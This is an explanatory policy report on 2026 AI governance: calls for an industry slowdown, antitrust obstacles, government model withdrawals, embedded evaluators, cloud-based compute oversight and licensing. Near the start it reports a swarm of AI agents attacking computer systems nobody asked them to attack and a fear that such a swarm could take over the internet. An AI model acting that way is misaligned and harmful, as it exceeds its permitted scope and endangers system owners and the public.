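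### The call to slow down

Slowing down is harder to promise, because a company that does it alone falls behind its competitors. On 12 September 2026, days after an Anthropic employee resigned over safety, the company's chief executive asked the whole industry to slow down together. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked machines.

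He proposed three steps. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, chiefly China.

*Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reported the same day that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all said they agreed on the need for a slower pace. Fifty chief executives would probably not have answered that quickly. But agreeing did not commit them to anything, and ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) listed obstacles to acting on it, including competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and President Trump's opposition.

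The first step went ahead at Anthropic and OpenAI. No common limit on the pace of development had emerged publicly by early December.

On 29 September, Trump got the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia to sign the one-page Accord on Super Intelligence at the White House. He called it "morally binding". The accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also reported that the accord is voluntary. Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

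There were so few companies that the president could meet all of them at once. He got signatures on an agreement, but it had no penalties and no limit on pace. On the day of the signing, Basu notes, OpenAI launched a range of products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, and reporters had obtained a draft prospectus in which Anthropic described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

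Companies behind the leaders could also undermine a slowdown. Mozilla estimates that open-weight models lag by 4.4 months, and METR estimates a doubling time of 3.6 months. On those figures, if the leaders slowed to one doubling every 7.2 months while the others kept to the old rate, they would catch up in 8.8 months. The others might slow down too, since some of them learn from the leaders' models. Still, a pact meant to last for years would need to include more than the few companies that can most easily talk to each other.

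### Why rivals may not be allowed to agree

Amodei described some forms of coordination on the pace of development as "legally challenging". Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without examining their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. If rivals agree to improve their products more slowly, customers get worse products than they otherwise would. Preventing a catastrophe may not count in the agreement's favor, because it isn't obviously a benefit to competition.

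The Supreme Court considered a similar argument in 1978. The National Society of Professional Engineers had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected this defence because it amounted to saying that competition itself was harmful. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks the ruling arguably prevents agencies from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examined the problem mainly under European law in a 2021 article, also called *AI & Antitrust*. They concluded that some of the cooperation that safety researchers recommended could conflict with competition law, and looked for ways to reduce the conflict.

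Having few developers makes the legal problem worse. If two developers out of fifty agreed to slow down, their customers could go to the other forty-eight, but if the leading four agreed, a customer with a very hard task would have nowhere comparable to go. A court therefore has the most reason to suspect the agreement that would do the most for safety.

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports their claim that a coordinated slowdown could harm paying subscribers. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not leaked documents, and says the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in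 public".

The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer to coordinate. Two days after it appeared, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow waiver, and the plaintiffs argue that the companies therefore knew the antitrust risk and went ahead anyway. They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

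One weakness in the case is that several executives can say an industry should slow down without agreeing to do so, and talks about safety need not include any deal on pace. The plaintiffs also have to show that they lost something. If the companies kept improving their models as fast as they could, that would help their defence in court, though it would be a setback for Amodei's plan.

Even a weak case can discourage cooperation, because the plaintiffs want treble damages. If a court found that a slowdown had cost ten million subscribers $1 a month each for a year, the loss would be $120 million and the companies would owe $360 million.

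In the cooperation game from Askell and colleagues, a liability law makes cooperating on safety the better choice for a company that trusts its rival enough. If the threat of antitrust damages then lowers the payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 2, cooperating is no longer the better choice, however much the companies trust each other.

### Proposals for an exemption

Congress could remove the antitrust threat by granting AI companies an exemption. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that earlier in 2026 senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill while it was under negotiation. According to the complaint, Congress had not enacted an exemption by the time of the lawsuit in September.

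AI companies have also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration sees the request as an attempt to keep competitors out, according to the title of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Critics of corporate power agree. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse and propose a different structure for safety talks.

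The suspicion is reasonable even if the executives are sincere, because a shared limit on the pace of AI development would tend to keep companies in their current order, with Anthropic ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company calling for restraint was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

Most of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted opposed an exemption, and several preferred guidance from the antitrust agencies. A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department, which may reply in a "business review letter" that it does not intend to sue, and the Federal Trade Commission can issue an advisory opinion. One expert cited a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The Chamber is a business lobby and does not name the experts or say how many replied, so their answers are more useful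 for their arguments than as a measure of expert opinion.

A letter would reassure companies that want to share test methods or warn each other of attacks. It would probably reassure them less about an agreement on pace, since private plaintiffs could still sue.

Congress could instead set the pace, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would include risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, pacing, and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Such a law could bind fifty developers as well as five, although inspecting fifty would cost more. The turn to legislation suggests that having few companies had not been enough. It is less clear whether antitrust law or a lack of will was the main obstacle, because the only step that went ahead was also the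 only one that each company could take alone.

### The encryption findings

Anthropic and OpenAI coordinated on a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December. They disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies had told the US government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They also promised safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

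The remedy is to switch to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer standards based on different mathematics. Both companies brought their switch forward by several years, to the first half of 2027. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, described the joint statement as rare. The statement followed a week of conflicting warnings that had unsettled markets. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that the companies and the Trump administration coordinated their messages.

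The New York Times had reported that the National Security Agency asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The joint statement announces no pause and cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If the report is right, the companies cooperated on secrecy but did not publicly accept the request to pause.

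Having few developers probably made coordination easier. If each company has a 95% chance of keeping a secret, two companies will both keep it 90% of the time, while twenty will all keep it only 36% of the time. Two companies can also agree on a text in a few days.

But this was an easy test of cooperation, because neither company had much to gain by not cooperating. Publishing an attack on the internet's encryption would bring no customers and a lot of trouble. In the racing model, by contrast, a company gains by cutting corners while its rivals hold back. Larger groups can also cooperate when their interests coincide. According to *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (Chan, 2026), Google, Amazon and Apple were among the companies that supported the government's call to switch.

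Secrecy may not last long either. Two companies found weaknesses independently within a few months, which suggests that a third could. As Anthropic and OpenAI wrote, "American labs are not the only research labs". The restriction gives defenders some time to change their systems, but how much depends on how quickly developers outside the agreement progress.

### Government testing and a forced withdrawal

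The federal government has more direct means of control than making requests. An executive order in early June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before their release. Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that OpenAI published its own blueprint for federal rules the day after the order.

The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which were unavailable until 1 July. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October article in *Lawfare*, argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

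The withdrawal is the best evidence that a government can stop a frontier model. Officials took two models off the market for 19 days, and one of the world's leading developers complied. It is much harder to judge whether this made anyone safer. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework, so outsiders cannot easily check which dangers the tests cover or what a model must do to pass.

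Export controls would have applied to Anthropic even with fifty American competitors. Customers used its models through computers the company controlled, and this mattered more than the number of competitors because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release.

Having few developers does reduce the staff needed for routine testing. If each developer released four models a year and testing each model occupied a team for 30 days, five developers would need 600 team-days of testing a year, which two teams could manage. Fifty developers would need 6,000 team-days, or about 17 teams. That difference matters to an agency that struggles to hire specialists, but the US government could afford 17 teams.

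Concentration also carries a risk if the regulator abuses its power, because a government that can halt a few companies' products can put heavy pressure on any one of them. Basu describes Amodei as a bogeyman for Trump's supporters, and a withdrawal order from a hostile administration could serve political ends as well as public safety. Nothing public shows that the June order did so, but because the evidence is secret, outsiders would struggle to tell whether an order was justified or punitive.

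### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators can observe a company from the inside without waiting for a crisis. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff members access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

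OpenAI followed in mid-November by making agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which it described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

The arrangement soon produced findings that Anthropic had reason not to want. On 5 November METR published an assessment based partly on the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. In a separate review, METR said that Anthropic had understated the acceleration in its August risk report.

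METR did what an outside overseer is supposed to do when it examined private evidence and publicly disagreed with Anthropic. On 10 November Anthropic disclosed to investors that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models, so the timing does not prove that METR changed the company's mind.

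Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. That may well be true, and openness creates the same difficulty in the racing model. But the redactions leave readers to trust METR's judgement about evidence they cannot see, and competition between a few companies is enough to cause this problem.

The comparison with banking is also incomplete. Karpf's *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) objects that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can report that a company has broken a promise, but it cannot fine the company or stop a training run. Anthropic and OpenAI also invited their evaluators in, and could presumably end the arrangement unless a law required it to continue.

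Having few developers helps this kind of oversight more than any other, because few people can assess frontier training. METR now works inside two rival companies, so it is the closest thing to the trusted inspector that would spare companies from monitoring each other. It would need to be careful about what it passed between them, because competitors can break antitrust law even when they coordinate through an intermediary.

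Still, several companies had been at the frontier for years before any of them allowed this access. The small number of developers made embedded evaluators affordable, but the companies more likely accepted them in 2026 because of the summer's incidents and pressure from employees and the public.

### Racing in a small field

The companies have kept racing as well. Karpf describes the industry as a handful of companies in an outright race for customers and investors' money. Amodei argues that Anthropic can do more to move its rivals towards safer practices when it is in the lead, but he concedes that being ahead "accelerates the field".

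There is no way to test whether fifty frontier developers would have raced harder than the few that exist, but simulation games let people watch a small group of simulated competitors race more than once. *Intelligence Rising* is a tabletop game in which players act as governments and technology companies, such as the United States, China, Google and Baidu, competing to develop transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours.

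In these games the companies generally raced. They stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Players struggled to cooperate and usually managed it only when a government intervened, by nationalising companies or forming partnerships with them. Even when players had agreed to slow down and focus on safety, they found it hard to trust each other, and deception was common.

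Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time. The companies tended to side with their own governments, and the side losing the race often used military force to stop the winners from deploying their systems. Stealing model weights or research secrets was among the most common moves. Good outcomes almost always required coordination between players who had strong reasons to compete.

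The games are suggestive, but they were not an experiment. The lessons come from what the three lead facilitators recalled when an independent specialist questioned them in a structured way, not from a count of what happened in each game. The designers built the game around a race and meant it partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risk, so it is unsurprising that players raced. Unlike real executives, the people playing them also had no shareholders, employees or lawyers to answer to.

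All the games had only a few main actors, typically four or more, so they cannot show whether a larger field would do worse, as the safety argument claims. They are evidence against the stronger claim that a few players will cooperate if left to themselves. The facilitators observed that cooperation usually came from above, which also fits the events of 2026, when the president convened the accord, the Commerce Department forced the withdrawal, and Amodei eventually asked Congress for a speed limit.

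## Whether control can be spread without losing oversight

Compute governance would rely largely on the companies whose market power the critics want to reduce. A regulator looking for large training runs would ask Nvidia where its chips had gone and Amazon, Google and Microsoft who was renting them. If competition policy succeeded and fifty companies did the work of those four, the regulator would have more companies to question, and a developer turned away by one could try another.

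The conflict is sharper for rented computing than for chips. A chip registry could start at TSMC's factories even if ten designers split Nvidia's market, but only a data centre's operator knows what its chips are doing.

### Cloud companies as intermediaries for regulators

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) proposes that cloud companies protect models from theft, keep records of who uses large amounts of compute, verify what those customers are doing, and cut off customers who break the rules. Banks have a similar role in fighting money laundering.

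A cloud company can do much of this without reading its customers' code or data, because it already knows how many chips each customer rents and for how long. A customer who rents 10,000 H100s for four weeks can carry out at most about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. At a quarter of peak speed, the total is about 6 × 10²⁴, enough to train the hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters. Training also looks different from inference, because a training run keeps thousands of chips busy and exchanging data day and night, while the load from inference rises and falls with the number of people using the model.

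Heim and colleagues used the 2023 US executive order on AI as their case study. The order required the Commerce Department to draft rules that would make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

The scheme is weakest where a developer owns its computers. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI accounted for 52% of the compute that the five frontier developers were using at the end of 2025, and each has large data centres within its own corporate group. Google would in effect be reporting on itself, so a regulator would need its own inspectors in those data centres.

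Customer checks also get weaker as the number of providers grows. Suppose each provider has a 95% chance of spotting a customer who uses a false identity. Someone who tries three providers has a 14% chance of getting past at least one, and someone who tries twenty has a 64% chance. If the providers shared the details of everyone they caught, the chance would fall back towards 5%.

Reporting has a similar problem. A developer could split a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations equally among three providers, so that each sees only 4 × 10²⁵, below the old order's threshold of 10²⁶. A regulator could detect this by requiring reports from 10²⁵ upwards and adding them together, provided every cloud company identified the customer in the same way. But if the developer used twenty providers, each would see only 6 × 10²⁴ and none would have to report.

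A regulator could probably cope with far more providers than exist now. A developer needs about 51,000 H100s to finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at a quarter of peak speed. If about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, that would be enough for around 310 such clusters. Even if each had a different owner, there would be around 310 companies to supervise, far fewer than the roughly 4,000 commercial banks that American regulators supervise. But the world's compute roughly triples each year, so after two more years there would be about 2,800 such clusters unless the 10²⁶ threshold rose.

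### European rules for Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds

The European Union is already trying to make it easier for customers to leave the two largest cloud companies. Its Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes extra duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that many businesses need to reach their customers. On 25 June 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, announced its preliminary view that Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure should be designated as gatekeepers (*Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026).

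Neither AWS nor Azure meets the DMA's numerical thresholds, so the Commission relied on their market position. It pointed to the cost of switching and to their investments, which seem to have far outpaced competitors'. It also said that Amazon's and Microsoft's AI tools and partnerships "have become a decisive factor in cloud procurement", and that AWS and Azure appear to keep much of the new demand that AI creates.

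*EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to decide in November, although the date could slip. *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* (Pritchard, 2026) reports that two unnamed sources have since told Reuters the Commission will designate both services, but that it still had not done so by 6 December.

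After a designation, Amazon and Microsoft would have six months to stop favouring their own products, make their services work with rivals' services and let customers move their data. Fines can reach 10% of a company's global sales, or 20% for repeated breaches. AWS objects that the EU's Data Act already regulates cloud computing and that more rules could deter investment. The two laws do overlap, since from 12 January 2027 the Data Act bans cloud companies from charging customers to switch.

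The DMA also bars gatekeepers from using their business customers' private data to compete with them. That would address one of Anthropic's complaints about its suppliers, at least in Europe. It would also make cloud reporting safer for customers, because a cloud company that checks on a rival for the government will learn things about that rival.

But the rules would help a start-up that pays by the month more than a frontier developer. Anthropic would probably still owe Amazon its minimum payments even if it could easily move its data. The two designations would not cover Google's cloud, though Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute. The Commission also has a third investigation open into whether the DMA's duties suit cloud computing.

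Making it easier to switch cloud providers would weaken oversight only slightly. A customer could more easily leave a provider that asked too many questions, but a customer that moved from Azure to AWS would still be renting from a large company that regulators know well.

### Merger control and Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Merger control can stop a company from gaining more power through acquisitions, but it doesn't reduce the power the company already has. In the United States, companies must notify the government of large deals and wait for a review. If officials are concerned, they can ask for more information, known as a "second request", and then sue to block the deal.

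On 3 September 2026 Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face, the open-weight model host where Luccioni worked, for $12.93 billion. Hugging Face holds more than 3 million models and 500,000 datasets and has 18 million developers as users, according to *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* (方, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of foreign press reports. Nvidia says the purchase supports an open alternative to closed systems such as OpenAI's, and promises to keep the site open to other chip and cloud companies.

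The Justice Department is asking whether buying Hugging Face would give Nvidia control of an important distribution point for AI. EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026) attributes this to two people who spoke to Reuters and adds that CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry. According to 鲍's *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, a Chinese account of the same Reuters report, officials are also looking into whether Nvidia offered more chips to customers who bought its networking equipment and processors based on technology from Groq, a chip start-up. The wider investigation began under President Biden. As of the end of October, the department had announced neither a second request nor a challenge, and Nvidia expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

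A test based on market shares would miss most of the risk in Nvidia buying Hugging Face. The two companies mainly sell different things, so the purchase would leave the HHI for AI chips unchanged. The danger is that Nvidia could make models that run best on its own chips easier to find on Hugging Face, or put less work into supporting AMD's chips.

Blocking the purchase of Hugging Face would barely weaken oversight. Under any owner, the company can remove a dangerous model from its site but cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded.

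The larger weakness of merger control is that companies can often acquire another company's technology and staff without a merger. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and recruited its engineers, much as Microsoft had done with Inflection AI. The Justice Department has examined the Groq deal too, so officials can review deals that aren't structured as mergers if they notice them.

### Separating cloud companies from AI developers

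Structural separation would go further by forbidding a company to own both a cloud business and a frontier developer. Congress did something similar to railways in 1906, when it barred them from carrying most goods they produced themselves. A railway that owned coal mines could charge rival mines more for transport, just as a cloud company can serve its own AI lab first when chips are scarce.

American officials have shown little interest in doing this in AI. In November 2024 the Justice Department asked a court to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic, as part of its case about internet search. It dropped the request four months later. Breaking up Google itself would be much harder, and slow. The telephone monopoly AT&T broke up in 1984, ten years after the government sued it, which is longer than GPT-3 has existed.

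Separating AI labs from cloud companies could improve oversight through the cloud. If Google had to sell Google DeepMind, the lab would become an outside customer, and Google would hold the records of DeepMind's training runs without owning the lab. Google would also have less reason to spy on Anthropic's orders. But a very large customer can limit a cloud company's independence. Amazon's cloud division counts on Anthropic for so much of its future business that it would have a strong reason not to cut Anthropic off even if Amazon owned no models.

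It is unclear whether separation would produce more developers. Start-ups would gain a more neutral supplier, but Google DeepMind would lose the profits from search advertising and have to raise money from the same investors as OpenAI and Anthropic. If those investors refused, there would be one fewer frontier developer. Even if they agreed, DeepMind would need revenue from its models sooner, which could make it race harder.

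### Public computing

Governments can also build their own computers. In the United States, the National Science Foundation has run a pilot of the National AI Research Resource since January 2024 to give researchers access to computing, data and models. Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies contribute to the pilot, so universities that use it still depend on those companies.

Britain's largest public AI supercomputer is Isambard-AI in Bristol, which opened fully in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips of roughly H100 speed. If it did nothing else, it could train the hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model in about seven weeks, but a run of 10²⁶ operations would take more than two years. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 320 times as much compute as Isambard-AI has.

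In April 2025 the EU set out plans for up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, supported by a €20 billion fund. One gigafactory could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month and a half, even with chips no faster than H100s. But Epoch AI puts the price of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion. The whole fund would pay for little more than half of one, so the plan depends on private investors.

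A state-owned supercomputer like Isambard-AI helps both critics of industry concentration and advocates of safety. Academics could train and retrain models on it to study how the models behave, without asking a company for permission, and the state can see what every user is doing. Some users would test frontier models for danger.

Gigafactories are a harder case because companies could use them to train frontier models. In the racing model, more teams usually mean more risk. Governments could require safety tests in return for access, but a government that had spent billions on catching up with America would be under pressure to set easy ones. Even a large public facility would not reduce concentration in AI chips, the most concentrated part of the industry, if it bought them from Nvidia.

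### Licensing several competitors

Aviation and banking combine competition with close supervision. An aircraft maker cannot sell a new airliner until a regulator has certified the design. A bank needs a licence to open, must hold enough capital to survive losses, and must let examiners see its books. A similar system for AI would require a licence for any training run above a threshold. Developers would have to pass safety tests and admit inspectors, but could still compete for customers.

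No American law requires such a licence, although the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. A licensing law would also remove much of the need for an antitrust exemption.

Competition would make it easier for a regulator to suspend a developer. If five equal developers serve the whole market and the regulator suspends one, the other four can take over its customers by each serving 25% more. If there are only two equal developers, the remaining one has to double its output immediately, and hospitals or power companies may lose a service they rely on. A regulator that knows this will hesitate to suspend either developer, just as governments hesitate to let a very large bank fail.

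But licensing does not guarantee that several firms will survive. Boeing and Airbus make nearly all large airliners. The United States had more than 14,000 commercial banks in the mid-1980s and now has fewer than a third as many, though the end of restrictions on interstate banking accounts for much of that fall. In AI, the cost of computing would keep reducing the number of firms whatever the regulator did. The licensing authority might therefore need a duty to keep the market open, for example through Davidson and Hadshar's rule that the leading firm must sell rivals the weights of a weaker model.

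The main weakness is that a regulator would depend on the firms for expertise. America's aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. An AI regulator would start at an even bigger disadvantage, because so few people outside the firms have trained a frontier model. Howard's objection that a licensing board would itself hold great power also applies.

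### One pre-training project and many companies

Davidson instead suggests that a single, closely supervised project do all the pre-training and some safety research. Many companies would then train the resulting model further for particular uses and sell the products. Inspectors could concentrate on one project, nobody in the West would race to pre-train a bigger model, and customers could still choose between suppliers.

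The companies would also be a check on the project that it would lack if it kept its models to itself. If they had the weights, their engineers could look for a secret loyalty or other flaw, and the companies would have a commercial reason to find it before their customers did.

The risks depend largely on how the project shares the model. If ten companies each hold a copy of the weights, and each has an independent 10% chance of losing them to thieves in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is 65%. The project could instead keep the weights on its own computers and let companies adapt the model there. That would be more secure, but it would let the project watch what all the companies were doing and shut out any it disliked. The critics make the same complaint about Microsoft and Google, which, unlike the project, have each other as competitors.

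Pre-training is also a less natural place to draw the line than it used to be. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it said it had run reinforcement learning at the scale of pre-training. A company that did the same with the project's model could give it dangerous abilities that the project's inspectors had never tested. The regulator would therefore have to license the larger companies as well as supervise the project.

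The most serious problem is still the one Davidson and Hadshar raise, that a powerful project could drop the rules meant to restrain it. In this case, it would only have to stop sharing its model. A government could keep a second project running to give companies an alternative, but then it would no longer have a single project.

### Which measures both camps could accept

Merger control and public computing for research are the easiest measures for both camps to support. Merger control limits the companies' reach, public computing gives outsiders more independence, and both leave the chip supply chain and the cloud records intact. The European gatekeeper rules also belong in this group if customers' identity and compute records move with them between providers. But these measures give neither camp much, and even together they would leave the same five companies training the largest models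 for some years.

Opening the cloud market to many small providers would reduce dependence on the hyperscalers but weaken oversight. Shared customer checks would reduce the loss of oversight, but only if the new providers had to take part. A single pre-training project would be easier to oversee because inspectors would have one site to watch, but everyone else would depend on the people who ran it. Safety researchers who fear a coup would reject such a project for much the same reason as the critics.

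Licensing could spread control and preserve oversight if there were capable inspectors and at least three or four developers. But a regulator that relied on the largest developer's engineers would protect that company without controlling it. The effects of structural separation and of gigafactories are even harder to predict, because both depend on whether investors would fund developers without a hyperscaler's backing.
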